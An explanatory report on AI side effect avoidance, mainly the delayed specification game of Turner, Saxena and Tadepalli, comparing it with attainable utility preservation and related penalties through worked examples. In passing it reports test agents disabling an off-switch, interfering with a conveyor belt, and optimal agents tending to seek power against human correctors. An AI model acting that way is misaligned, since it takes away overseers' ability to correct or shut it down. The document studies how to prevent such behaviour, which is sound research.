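# Side Effect Avoidance as Acting Before the True Goal Is Known: The Delayed Specification Game of Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli

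## The problem of side effects and the question the paper asks

Side effect avoidance is a problem in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep artificial systems from doing unintended harm. It arises because designers usually state what they want done but omit nearly everything they want left alone. A robot told only to cross a room as fast as it can will go straight through a chair in its path, because its instruction gives furniture no weight. The broken chair is a side effect, meaning a change that the agent (the robot, or any program that chooses actions) causes, that its stated objective ignores, and that reduces what can still be achieved under the true objective the designers had in mind.

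Since 2016, researchers have proposed several penalties to make agents avoid such changes. In 2022, Alexander Matt Turner, Aseem Saxena and Prasad Tadepalli asked what problem those penalties are supposed to solve and proposed a formal answer.

### A room with a vase in it

The usual mathematical description of such an agent is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (complete descriptions of the situation), a set of actions, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state for a given current state and action. A reward function assigns a number to each state. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. A reward that arrives after $k$ steps is multiplied by $\gamma^k$, where the discount rate $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less.

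Suppose a robot has to cross a room from the door to the far side, two steps away, and a vase stands on the square between. Walking around the vase takes four steps. A state records where the robot is and whether the vase is whole. The reward is 1 on arrival at the far side, where the task ends, and 0 everywhere else. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, going straight is worth $0.9^2 = 0.81$ and going around is worth $0.9^4 \approx 0.66$.

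The optimal value $V^*(s)$ is the greatest discounted reward that any policy can collect from state $s$, so at the door it is 0.81. The action value $Q^*(s,a)$ is what the agent collects if it takes action $a$ now and acts as well as possible afterwards. At the door, this is 0.81 for stepping forward and 0.66 for stepping aside, so the robot breaks the vase to gain 0.15. Its model of the room may predict the breakage perfectly, but the reward function has no term for it. Such an imperfect objective is called a proxy reward.

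The same room has different values under a different reward function. Suppose the robot's next job is to put flowers in the vase. The optimal value for that job is positive while the vase is whole and zero once it is broken. An agent's attainable utility for a reward function is the most reward it could collect from a given state if it pursued that function.

In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the agent cannot see the whole state. It keeps a probability distribution over the hidden part, updates it with each observation, and picks the actions that do best on average. The hidden part can include the reward function. Suppose the robot sees everything in the room but doesn't know whether its reward function ignores the vase, as above, or also deducts 1 point when the vase breaks. With the deduction, going straight is worth 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.09, while going round is still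 worth 0.66. If the robot puts the chance of the deduction above roughly 17 per cent, it does better on average to go round, even though no one has confirmed that the vase matters.

### Why designers reach for a general penalty

A designer could change the reward function to penalise breaking the vase, but *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) points out that a real environment holds many things like the vase, such as electrical sockets that a robot can short out and walls that it can damage. Identifying them all and penalising damage to each may not be feasible. The survey *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) recounts a real incident in which a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida ran over animal faeces and continued its cycle, smearing the mess around the house.

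The vacuum cleaner may only have been unable to recognise what it had hit, and the survey counts such failures of knowledge as side effects too. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) uses a narrower definition, counting only the side effects that would remain if an oracle gave the agent an optimal policy for its reward function. Breaking the vase still counts, since the robot does it by planning well. The narrower definition is the relevant one for the 2022 paper.

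Amodei and colleagues also gave reasons to think one remedy might cover many tasks. A painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture, although their jobs have little else in common. And a disruption is more likely to be bad than good, because the existing state of a room may already reflect what people want. So a designer could leave the harms unlisted and subtract a charge for impact in general:

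total reward = stated reward − weight × impact

Impact here means departure from a baseline, which is what would have happened otherwise, usually if the agent had done nothing. The penalty's weight has to deter needless damage while allowing necessary damage. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) argue that the penalty should exceed the small gain from walking through a vase, but not the large gain from breaking eggs when the task is to make an omelette. In the room above, a penalty of more than about 0.17 points for breaking the vase makes the robot go around it. This matches the 17 per cent threshold found earlier, because a certain loss of 0.17 points and a 17 per cent chance of losing a whole point are equal on average. At least in this toy case, then, a penalty on impact and uncertainty about the reward function are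 interchangeable.

### From changes in the world to changes in what is possible

The difficulty is then to define "impact". The first proposals measured change in the world. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) compared the world with the AI switched on to the world in which it was never switched on. They imagined describing both with millions or billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange, and penalising the AI for shifting the probabilities of their values. An AI that took over the planet would almost certainly affect some of these variables.

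Armstrong and Levinstein saw the problem with this themselves. Every action changes something, and in a chaotic system such as the weather, small changes grow. People care about important changes, but counting altered variables does not distinguish important changes from trivial ones. Amodei and colleagues noted that a measure of distance between states depends heavily on how the designer describes the states. For example, a spinning fan is constant under one description and always changing under another. A plain distance also has no direction, so it penalizes an agent as much for saving a vase that was about to break as for breaking one that was safe, as Krakovna (2018) pointed out in *AI Safety*.

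A natural correction is to penalise only what the agent cannot undo, by requiring that the starting state stay reachable. But if a person in the room eats lunch, the starting state becomes unreachable, so the agent has a reason to take the food away. And once the agent has done one irreversible thing, the starting state is already unreachable, so breaking a hundred vases draws the same penalty as breaking one.

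Krakovna and colleagues answered with relative reachability, which looks at every state and not only the starting one. Write $\text{reach}(x,y)$ for how easily an agent in state $x$ can get to state $y$: the expected value of a discount factor raised to the number of steps the best policy needs, which is 1 if the agent is already there and 0 if it can never arrive. If $s'$ is the baseline state and $s$ the state the agent has in fact produced, the penalty is

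$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{y \in \mathcal{S}} \max\big(\text{reach}(s',y) - \text{reach}(s,y),\, 0\big),$$

the average loss of reachability over all states $y$. Each broken vase cuts off more states, so each one adds to the bill.

Their test case came from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a suite of small grid environments for exposing unsafe behaviour. A box blocks the way to a goal. The short route pushes the box down into a corner, where it is permanently stuck, while a slightly longer route pushes it to the right, where the agent can still move it back. An agent penalised for making the starting state unreachable took the short route, because after either push the box and the agent can't both be returned to their original squares, so both routes received the maximum penalty. The agent with the relative reachability penalty took the longer route.

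But reachability treats all states alike, while a designer may care a great deal about some and not at all about others. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) replaced the list of states with a set of reward functions and measured how much an action changes the agent's attainable utility for each. Its method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), penalises both increases and decreases. The reward functions can be random, because the method assumes that the ability to pursue one goal is tied to the ability to pursue others. Spilled paint, for example, interferes with every objective that needs a clean factory floor, and a factory with broken machinery can't make any of the products that depend on it. If so, an agent that protects its ability to serve arbitrary goals will often protect its ability to serve the right one, even though the right one is not in the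 set.

### Specify, watch, correct

Turner and colleagues used an informal story to explain why that ability is worth protecting. Designers give an agent a reward function, and the agent works out a policy for it and follows it. The designers watch the agent, notice their mistakes and supply a better reward function, and the process repeats as many times as needed. The agent's performance counts over the whole sequence. If a factory robot drives to the wrong place in an early round, the next correction fixes the problem, but even a quick correction won't restore an expensive machine that the robot has wrecked.

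The story is a fair picture of practice. Lindner and colleagues likewise describe designers revising a reward function several times, and even then having no guarantee that the agent will behave as intended in a new situation. But the mathematics of AUP describes only a single agent with a penalty added to its reward. It includes no designer and no correction, and the penalty is not derived from the rounds of specification that motivate it.

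### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) had already modelled both parties in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which defined a game between a human and a robot who act in the same environment and receive the same reward. The human knows the reward function, but the robot starts with only a prior, a probability distribution over what the reward function might be. Because they share the human's actual reward, the robot gains by learning what the human wants, and the human gains by teaching it. Researchers now call games of this kind assistance games.

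One of their examples concerns a robot that will learn nothing more about what the human wants. The robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. The human values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, but the robot does not know θ. If every θ from 0 to 1 is equally likely, a batch of a single product is worth 45 on average and the mixed batch is worth 50, so the robot should make the mixed batch. In general, a robot that will get no more information should maximise the average of the reward functions it considers possible. If more information is coming, that average omits the value of being in a good position when the information arrives.

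Assistance games look harder to solve than ordinary decision problems because each player's best policy depends on the other's. Rohin Shah and colleagues simplified them by showing that, once the human's policy is fixed, finding the assistant's best policy amounts to solving a single-agent POMDP, as Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) summarise in *AssistanceZero*. The human becomes part of the environment, and the reward function is the hidden part of the state, as in the room with the vase. POMDPs are still hard to solve at scale, and for years researchers tried assistance games only with around ten candidate reward functions or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues have since trained an assistant that helps people build houses in the video game Minecraft, with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and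 colleagues give the first provably efficient learning algorithms for a version in which the human and assistant interact repeatedly.

### The gap and the proposed answer

Amodei and colleagues suggested in 2016 that uncertainty about the reward function might by itself make an agent careful. Researchers then proposed penalties based mostly on intuitions about impact, and judged them by how they performed in small test environments. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues called attainable utility and their own earlier penalty, relative reachability, "somewhat ad-hoc". Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli made the more general complaint that researchers had not agreed on which optimisation problem side effect methods solve. Without that agreement, it is hard to say what would make a penalty correct, rather than just able to pass the existing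 tests.

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli answer that the agent is playing an assistance game in which the human reveals the whole true reward function at one random time and gives no hint of it beforehand. Until that moment, the agent should do as well as it can on its best guess of the reward function while staying able to serve whatever objective the human reveals.

Two everyday cases in the paper have this structure. A driver waiting for a customer does not yet know the destination, and so has reason to wait with a full tank at a spot with good roads in several directions. A restaurant does not know which dish it will have to cook next, so using up the last of an ingredient that half the menu needs would be a mistake. Neither the driver nor the restaurant needs a theory of "impact" to prepare for an instruction that they expect but cannot predict.

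The work is chapter 3 of Turner's doctoral thesis at Oregon State University, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022), dated May 2022. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli posted it as a separate paper that June and revised it in November for the ML Safety Workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. The chapter fits a little awkwardly in the thesis because it recommends that an agent keep its options open. Chapter 4 proves that in many environments most reward functions lead an optimal agent to do this, and Turner treats it there as a danger.

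Researchers disagree about how much the proposal achieves. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli hold that an agent should avoid side effects when it can learn its true objective only after a delay. Krakovna and colleagues assume that the agent may later have other tasks in the same environment, and they reward it for remaining able to do them. Their model has no human who reveals anything to the agent. Researchers who put human control first object that an agent may preserve its own options at the expense of the people who are supposed to correct it. Sceptics, who now include Turner, doubt that stating precisely what an agent should want helps much in training a system that wants it.

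## The case for the thesis: what the best policy does while it waits

In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) give their agent a single objective, which is to collect as much true reward as possible. They add no penalty for impact and no list of things to leave alone, so any avoidance of side effects must follow from that objective.

### The rules of the game

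As in any assistance game, the true reward function comes from a prior, here written $\mathcal{D}$, and only the human sees which function it is. The rest of the set-up is strict:

- The environment has finitely many states and the assistant has finitely many actions. The outcomes of actions may be random.
- Both players see the current state in full, so the reward function is the only thing the assistant can't see.
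- Reward depends on the current state alone. Any assignment of numbers to states can be a reward function, although the theorems need the prior to keep those numbers within fixed bounds.
- At each step the human either does nothing or announces the complete true reward function. Neither choice changes the state of the world, so the human cannot tidy up, demonstrate the task or pull the assistant away from the vase.
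- The announcement, or correction, comes at a random time $t$ with distribution $\mathcal{T}$. Nothing the assistant does makes it come sooner or later.

Turner concedes in the thesis that this human is simplistic, but argues that the model still fits many real situations. The simplicity also makes the assistant's caution easier to interpret. In most assistance games the assistant learns about the reward function by watching the human, so it can be hard to tell whether it holds back to protect something or to gather evidence. In this game the assistant has no evidence to gather before the correction and nothing left to learn after it, so any caution it shows comes from the wait.

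### Why only the waiting period needs a policy

After the correction, the assistant knows the reward function and can see the world, so it faces an ordinary Markov decision process. By Lemma 2.3, if the game has a solution, it has one in which the assistant follows an optimal policy for the announced reward function from then on. This holds because the human only ever announces the true function, and no policy earns more reward under that function than an optimal one.

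That leaves the prefix policy, the rule the assistant follows until the human announces the true reward function. The timing of the announcement does not depend on which reward function is the true one, so the assistant learns nothing from the human's silence and its beliefs stay at the prior. Until the announcement, a step spent in state $s$ is therefore worth $\bar R(s)$ on average, where $\bar R$ is the mean of the candidate reward functions weighted by their prior probability.

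### Splitting the return in two

Suppose the correction comes at step $t$, with the assistant in state $s_t$. If the announced function is $R$, the assistant can collect $V^*_R(s_t)$ from there. Write $V^*_{\mathcal D}(s)$ for the average of $V^*_R(s)$ over the prior. The expected return of a prefix policy is then

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=0}^{t-1}\gamma^i \bar R(s_i) + \gamma^t V^*_{\mathcal D}(s_t)\Big],$$

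where the expectation covers both the correction time and the states visited. The factor $1-\gamma$ only changes the units, so that a reward of 1 on every step forever is worth 1 and not $1/(1-\gamma)$.

This formula already contains the trade-off. To state it more cleanly, the authors use a quantity called POWER, which comes from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*:

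$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\big(V^*_{\mathcal D}(s) - \bar R(s)\big).$$

POWER is the average optimal value with two adjustments. The definition subtracts $\bar R(s)$ because the agent is already in $s$ and can't change the reward there. It also rescales optimal values to the size of a single step's reward, because they tend to grow without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. POWER can't exceed the average, over the prior, of the best state's reward. A state reaches this upper bound if the agent can move from it to any state in one step and then stay there.

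Rearranging the definition gives $V^*_{\mathcal D}(s) = \bar R(s) + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s)$. Putting this into the expected return yields Theorem 2.7:

$$\text{expected return} = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=0}^{t}\gamma^i \bar R(s_i)\Big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{t+1}\,\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s_t)\big].$$

The first term is the average reward up to and including the correction step. The sum now runs to $t$ because it includes the reward at that step, which was previously counted in $V^*_{\mathcal D}$. The second term is the assistant's ability to pursue whatever goal it has just learned.

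The theorem is the strongest part of the authors' case because it is an identity that holds for every distribution of correction times, and its proof doesn't rely on intuitions about what counts as an impact. Anyone who accepts the game's rules and wants true reward has to accept the trade-off, so a critic has to dispute the rules. The second term also depends only on the state the assistant is in when the correction arrives, so the assistant can knock a chair over and lose nothing from that term if the chair is upright again by then.

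Proposition 2.8 covers the cases in which only the POWER term affects which policy is best. If $\bar R$ is the same in every state, the first term is the same for every policy, so the best policy spends the whole wait getting into a position with high POWER. $\bar R$ is the same everywhere when the prior draws each state's reward independently from the same distribution, which gives the assistant no idea which states are good. Only the POWER term matters at $\gamma = 1$ too, because the objective is then the long-run average reward, and a finite wait contributes nothing to it.

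If instead POWER is the same everywhere, nothing the assistant does affects its later prospects, and it should maximise $\bar R$ until the correction. POWER is nearly the same everywhere in worlds where a patient agent can quickly undo anything. Turner, Smith and colleagues prove that if two states can each reach the other in one step, their POWER differs by at most $1-\gamma$ times the range of possible rewards, which is very little for such an agent. So a patient agent in this game has a strong reason to be careful only where some changes are hard to reverse, which fits the usual examples of side effects.

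### A constant chance of correction

For a general $\mathcal{T}$, the best prefix policy may depend on the time step. An assistant that knows the correction will come at step 100 can optimize $\bar R$ for most of the time and prepare for the true goal near the end, as long as it does nothing irreversible. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli get a simpler answer by assuming that the correction arrives with the same probability $p$ at every step. The probability that it comes at step $t$ is then $(1-p)^{t-1}p$, a geometric distribution, and the average wait is $1/p$ steps.

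They give two reasons for using a geometric distribution. First, a designer may have only a rough idea of the average wait. Among distributions over whole numbers of steps with a given average, the geometric one has the greatest entropy, so using it adds the fewest assumptions beyond that average. Second, it is memoryless. If the goal has not arrived after 50 steps, the expected remaining wait is the same as at the start, so the best action in a given state never changes.

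Under this assumption, Theorem 2.9 turns the game into an ordinary Markov decision process with the reward function

$$R'(s) = (1-p)\,\bar R(s) + p\,V^*_{\mathcal D}(s)$$

and the discount rate $(1-p)\gamma$. Any policy that is optimal for this process is an optimal prefix policy.

The derivation is a matter of counting when each term applies. The assistant collects $\bar R(s_i)$ as part of the waiting period only if the correction has not come by step $i$, which has probability $(1-p)^i$. It collects $V^*_{\mathcal D}(s_i)$ only if the correction comes at exactly step $i$, which has probability $(1-p)^{i-1}p$. Adding up over all steps after the start gives

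$$\sum_{i\ge 1}\big((1-p)\gamma\big)^i\Big[\bar R(s_i) + \frac{p}{1-p}\,V^*_{\mathcal D}(s_i)\Big],$$

and multiplying by $1-p$ turns the bracket into $R'$. The starting state adds a constant that no policy can change. Turner reports being surprised that the new discount rate is lower than $\gamma$. One way to see why it must be is that the prefix policy has only a $1-p$ chance of still being in charge at the next step, and $V^*_{\mathcal D}$ already accounts for everything after it hands over.

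Krakovna and colleagues had already used a method in which a hypothetical new task arrives with constant probability $1-\gamma$ at each step, or for certain when the current task ends. The new task is to reach a goal state, and every state is equally likely to be the goal. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli call this approximately a special case of Theorem 2.9. It can't be an exact one, because equally likely goals make $\bar R$ the same everywhere, and by Proposition 2.8 the agent would then have no present task. Krakovna and colleagues supply the present task as a separate reward that the agent knows for certain. They also choose the importance of future tasks by hand, at the highest value that still lets the agent finish its current task, whereas $p$ determines that importance in the game.

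### What the reduction saves

In general, problems with a hidden part are very hard to solve exactly. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) showed that finding an optimal policy is PSPACE-complete when the agent sees the state only partially. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest ones solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and researchers generally believe they can take exponential time. When the agent sees the whole state, finding an optimal policy takes only polynomial time.

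Finding the best policy can be hard even when only the goal is hidden. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan, Tadepalli and colleagues, 2014) studies an assistant that sees the whole world and everything the human does, but not what the human is trying to achieve. For example, the assistant might be helping someone find a folder on a computer. Deciding whether it can reach a given expected reward within a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete, even if every action has a predictable result. The best action can depend on everything that has happened so far, since anything the human did earlier may be evidence about the goal.

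The delayed specification game avoids this because the assistant keeps its prior until the correction and is certain of the true goal afterward. With a constant $p$, the current state is therefore enough to choose an action.

The saving is limited, though, because writing down $R'$ requires computing $V^*_{\mathcal D}$, which means solving one ordinary decision process for each candidate reward function. This is easy for two candidates, but with a very large set of possible goals, a designer would have to sample them or estimate the average some other way.

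### The vase again, with a correction on the way

The following example is invented for this report. The agent starts in a state with no reward and must move to either B or W. In B, the vase is broken and the agent can never leave. In W, the vase is intact, and at each step the agent can stay or move to B. With probability 0.6, the true reward is 1 per step in B and 0 in W (perhaps the designers only care about the space the vase was taking up). With probability 0.4, these rewards are reversed. The discount rate is 0.9.

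The average reward per step is 0.6 in B and 0.4 in W. An agent that expected no correction would go to B, where it could collect $0.6/(1-0.9) = 6$ on average, compared with 4 if it stayed in W. It would break the vase even though it was uncertain about the reward function.

Now suppose the correction arrives. In B the agent gets 10 if the broken vase is what the designers wanted and nothing otherwise, so $V^*_{\mathcal D}(B) = 6$. In W it can respond. If the true reward is in W it stays and gets 10. If the true reward is in B it moves there, one step late, and gets 9. So

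$$V^*_{\mathcal D}(W) = 0.4 \times 10 + 0.6 \times 9 = 9.4.$$

The POWER of B is $\frac{0.1}{0.9}(6-0.6) = 0.6$ and that of W is $\frac{0.1}{0.9}(9.4-0.4) = 1.0$. W has the highest POWER possible in this environment, because from W the agent can be in either rewarding state on the next step and stay there.

When $p = 0.1$, the average wait is ten steps. By Theorem 2.9, the agent solves a process with discount rate $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$, in which $R'(B) = 0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 6 = 1.14$ and $R'(W) = 0.9 \times 0.4 + 0.1 \times 9.4 = 1.30$. Going to B is worth $1.14/0.19 = 6$, as before. Waiting in W is worth $1.30/0.19$, or about 6.84, so the agent keeps the vase.

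Theorem 2.7 explains the difference. In its units, counting from the start state, B earns 0.28 from average reward and 0.26 from POWER, a total of 0.54. W earns 0.19 and 0.43, a total of 0.62. With W, the agent gives up some reward while it waits but gains more than that after the correction.

The best policy delays going to B only when $p$ is high enough. If the agent waits one step before going to B and the correction doesn't arrive, the agent loses $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$. If the correction does arrive, the agent gains $9.4 - 6 = 3.4$. Waiting is better when $3.4p > 0.2(1-p)$, which means when $p$ is above 1/18, or when the average wait is under 18 steps.

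| Chance of correction per step, $p$ | Average wait (steps) | Weight $p/(1-p)$ | Value of staying in W until correction | Value of B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 8.91 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.111 | 6.84 | 6 |
| 1/18 | 18 | 0.059 | 6.00 | 6 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.010 | 4.50 | 6 |

### Later correction means less weight on options

The third column of the table gives the odds that the correction arrives at any given step, which is the factor that multiplies $V^*_{\mathcal D}$ in the sum above. Proposition 3.3 of the paper rewrites this sum in a form that resembles AUP, with these odds in place of the penalty's weight.

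The weight $p/(1-p)$ goes to 0 as $p$ goes to 0, and grows without limit only as $p$ goes to 1. As $p$ goes to 0, the discount rate $(1-p)\gamma$ rises to $\gamma$, so in the limit the agent maximises $\bar R$ as though no correction were coming. The June 2022 version of the paper wrongly states that the weight grows without limit as $p$ goes to 0, and infers that the agent becomes more cautious the later it expects to be corrected. Turner repeats the mistake in the thesis, despite having reached the correct conclusion a few pages earlier from the theorem numbered 2.7 in the paper. The November version of the paper no longer contains the passage.

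A longer expected wait can make an agent less careful. In the vase example, an agent that expects to wait 100 steps on average breaks the vase at once. Designers who assume the opposite could wrongly expect a system they rarely check to be extra careful between checks.

A more patient agent keeps the vase even when it expects a longer wait. Raising the discount rate from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the break-even wait in the example from 18 steps to 198, and at $\gamma = 1$ the agent keeps the vase however long the average wait, as Proposition 2.8 implies. In other environments, a longer expected wait can instead lead the agent to do more to expand its options, because some options take time to build. For example, a driver has time to fill the tank when expecting a customer in half an hour, but not when expecting one within the minute.

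### The same trade-off in other problems

In *When to Commit and When to Defer*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) make much the same comparison without any hidden human objective. They study problems in which forecasts improve over time while some of the available actions expire. They compare the loss from acting late with the gain from choosing after new information arrives rather than before, when the action comes late in both cases. If the loss is no bigger than the gain, the agent can find an optimal decision for now among the actions that are about to expire, and everything else can wait.

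In the vase example, breaking the vase is the action that can wait. Breaking it one step late loses 0.2 in reward, and hearing from the human first gains $3.6p$ on average, so the loss and gain are again equal at $p = 1/18$. Liu and colleagues find a similar threshold in a stock-ordering problem, where a cheap supplier closes before the forecast update and a more expensive one stays open. If late orders from the more expensive supplier carry a small surcharge, it is still optimal to place them after the update. Above a surcharge of about 0.54 per unit, ordering early is optimal in some situations. Unlike the vase, which stays whole until the agent breaks it, their ordering options expire on a schedule.

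In *Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty*, Wang, Vladimirsky and Bizyaeva (2026) study an agent that gets its information gradually. It chooses between a reward of known size and one that it can only estimate from noisy readings, and it is penalized for every moment it delays. Delay is often optimal when the two rewards are hard to tell apart and the penalty for waiting is small. Each reading reduces the most that the next one can add, so eventually another reading isn't worth the delay. The agent also often does best to move first to a place where the readings are clearer. The assistant in the delayed specification game can't speed up its learning this way, because it can't ask the human anything or do anything else to make the announcement come sooner.

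## Whether attainable utility preservation solves the game

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) predates the delayed specification game by three years. If AUP solves the game anyway, the game explains why a method built on intuition works. If it doesn't, a designer has to decide whether the method or the game is flawed.

### The two reward functions side by side

For taking action $a$ in state $s$, an AUP agent receives

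$$R_{\text{env}}(s,a) - \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|Q_i^*(s,a) - Q_i^*(s,\varnothing)\big|.$$

Here $R_{\text{env}}$ is the proxy reward, $N$ is the number of auxiliary reward functions, $Q_i^*$ is the action value under the $i$-th of them, $\varnothing$ is the action of doing nothing, and λ is the penalty weight. Each penalty term compares the most reward the agent could collect under one auxiliary reward function if it takes $a$ now with the most it could collect if it does nothing for one step.

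Proposition 3.3 of the 2022 paper puts the solution of the game into a similar form. With a constant chance of correction $p$, a prefix policy is optimal if it maximises

$$R^{\mathcal M}(s_i) = \bar R(s_i) - \frac{p}{1-p}\,\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\mathbb{E}\big[V^*_R(s_i^{\varnothing})\big] - V^*_R(s_i)\Big]$$

at the discount rate $(1-p)\gamma$. The state $s_i^{\varnothing}$ is where some baseline policy would have been at step $i$. The average reward function takes the place of the proxy, the prior takes the place of the auxiliary set, and the odds of correction take the place of λ.

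The most important difference is the absolute value in AUP's formula, which penalises the agent for becoming more able to pursue an auxiliary goal as well as for becoming less able. In the game, more ability is good. The driver waiting for a customer should fill the tank, but AUP would penalise filling it. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, write AUP and relative reachability as one formula, a weighted sum of a function $f$ of the differences in value between the baseline and the actual state. For AUP, $f$ is the absolute value, and for relative reachability it counts only losses. The game's reward also fits this formula, with the plain difference as $f$, so gains offset losses.

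The baseline in Proposition 3.3 does not affect what the agent chooses. To prove the proposition, Turner and colleagues start from the reward in Theorem 2.9, which has no baseline, and subtract the average optimal value along the baseline policy's path. The agent cannot change that path, so this subtracts the same constant from every policy's return. The best prefix policy is therefore the same whether the baseline policy does nothing or smashes every vase. AUP's comparison restarts at each step from the agent's current state, so it does affect what the agent chooses.

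The weights also mean different things. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues loosely interpret λ as the designer's belief about how wrong the proxy might be. In the game, the prior represents that doubt, and $p/(1-p)$ depends only on when the correction is likely to come. The game also lowers the discount factor, while AUP leaves it at γ. According to Lindner and colleagues, designers usually start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does its task. They warn that a single step down can take the agent from doing nothing to doing harm.

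Turner and colleagues say in the 2022 paper that they have not derived any existing method as a solution to the game. They leave it to later work to find conditions under which AUP would be a solution.

A short calculation, which is not in the paper, gives some idea of how far apart the two are. Suppose that doing nothing leaves the state exactly as it is, that the proxy equals $\bar R$, that the auxiliary rewards follow the prior, and that the agent uses the game's shorter discount. Replace the absolute value with a plain difference, so that losses cost and gains pay. The agent then settles each change in ability once, when it happens, whereas $R^{\mathcal M}$ counts the change again on every later step. Adding up those later steps shows that the two rewards have the same best policies when

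$$\lambda = \frac{p}{1-(1-p)\gamma}.$$

In the earlier vase example, with γ = 0.9 and the break-even chance $p = 1/18$, this gives λ ≈ 0.37. The penalty for breaking the vase is then 0.37 × 3.06 ≈ 1.13, which exactly cancels the extra average reward in B. With the absolute value restored, the penalty rises to about 1.53, because the agent is also penalized for being better placed if the designers turn out to want the vase gone. It would then keep the vase for average waits of up to 24 steps, whereas the game's solution keeps it only for waits of up to 18.

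So if the world changes only when the agent acts, and most changes are losses, a suitably tuned AUP is close to the right answer but slightly too cautious. Its errors are larger where useful preparation is possible, as with the driver's tank, and where the world changes by itself.

### Why AUP charges for gains and compares with doing nothing

Neither choice was arbitrary. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues tested AUP and several altered versions of it in five small gridworlds:

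- **Options:** reach a goal without pushing a crate irreversibly into a corner.
- **Damage:** reach a goal without bumping into a human who paces back and forth.
- **Correction:** leave an off-switch alone, although the agent will shut down after two steps unless it disables the switch.
- **Offset:** save a vase from the end of a conveyor belt and don't put it back.
- **Interference:** don't stop a pallet that is on its way to a human.

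The full AUP agent, which had a perfect model of each world and planned nine steps ahead, passed all five tests. A version penalized only for losses in attainable utility disabled the off-switch, because staying on caused no such loss. This is why AUP also penalizes gains.

The other failures came from the baseline, the state with which the agent compared the world. When the baseline was a world in which the agent had never acted, the agent rescued the vase, collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase was already gone in the baseline world. When the baseline was the starting state, the agent blocked the pallet. The stepwise baseline, which makes a new comparison with inaction at each step, avoided both failures.

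The auxiliary reward functions in these tests were random, and five of them were enough in Options. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli then applied the method to SafeLife, a game with billions of states based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of living cells grow and die by fixed rules. They used a single auxiliary reward, the output of a small network trained to compress what the agent saw while moving at random. They measured side effects by how much the agent disturbed patterns of green cells that did not affect its proxy reward.

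On one task, AUP caused 28 per cent as many side effects as an agent trained by the same algorithm (PPO) without a penalty. On the hardest task, it caused 39 per cent as many and earned 11 per cent more reward. On the other two, it caused about 75 and 63 per cent as many, and it earned less reward on the second of these. Using more auxiliary rewards lowered the average reward on the easiest task from 30.9 to 9.6 with four and to 0.2 with eight, which Turner and colleagues could not explain. The SafeLife results are good evidence that AUP can reduce damage outside toy worlds, but nobody corrected the agent in these tests, so they don't show how well it would have served a new goal.

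### Future tasks and the sushi on the belt

The method closest to the game is the one Krakovna and colleagues published in 2020. Until the current task ends, the bonus it adds for being able to do other tasks later is

$$r_{\text{aux}}(s) = \beta(1-\gamma)\sum_i F(i)\,V_i^*(s).$$

Here $F(i)$ is the probability that the next task is to reach goal state $i$, and β is the importance of future tasks. If the agent needs $n$ steps to reach the goal, $V_i^*(s)$ is $\gamma^n$.

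This bonus has an unwanted effect in one of their gridworlds, where a dish of sushi travels along a conveyor belt towards a diner who will eat it. Some possible future tasks involve the sushi, so the agent goes out of its way to take the dish off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference, meaning a departure from the default course of events for some purpose other than the current task. Their formal test sets the task reward to zero. If any policy then earns a larger bonus than the baseline policy, the agent has an incentive to interfere.

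To remove the incentive to interfere, Krakovna and colleagues run a second, imaginary agent that has followed the baseline policy from the start. The real agent gets credit for a future task only once both agents have reached the goal, so if the real one needs $n$ steps and the imaginary one needs $n'$, the credit is $\gamma^{\max(n,n')}$. Matching the baseline earns full credit, so the agent gains nothing by doing better. It has no reason to save the sushi, because the imaginary agent would have let the diner eat it. Krakovna and colleagues prove that, in worlds without randomness, this version never gives an incentive to interfere and creates the same incentives as their earlier relative reachability penalty.

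Random events are harder to handle. Suppose a visitor knocks over a vase one time in ten. The agent should not interfere when that happens, but it should also not break the vase itself the other nine times, so it has to know which case it is in. Krakovna and colleagues see no clear way to do this outside a simulator.

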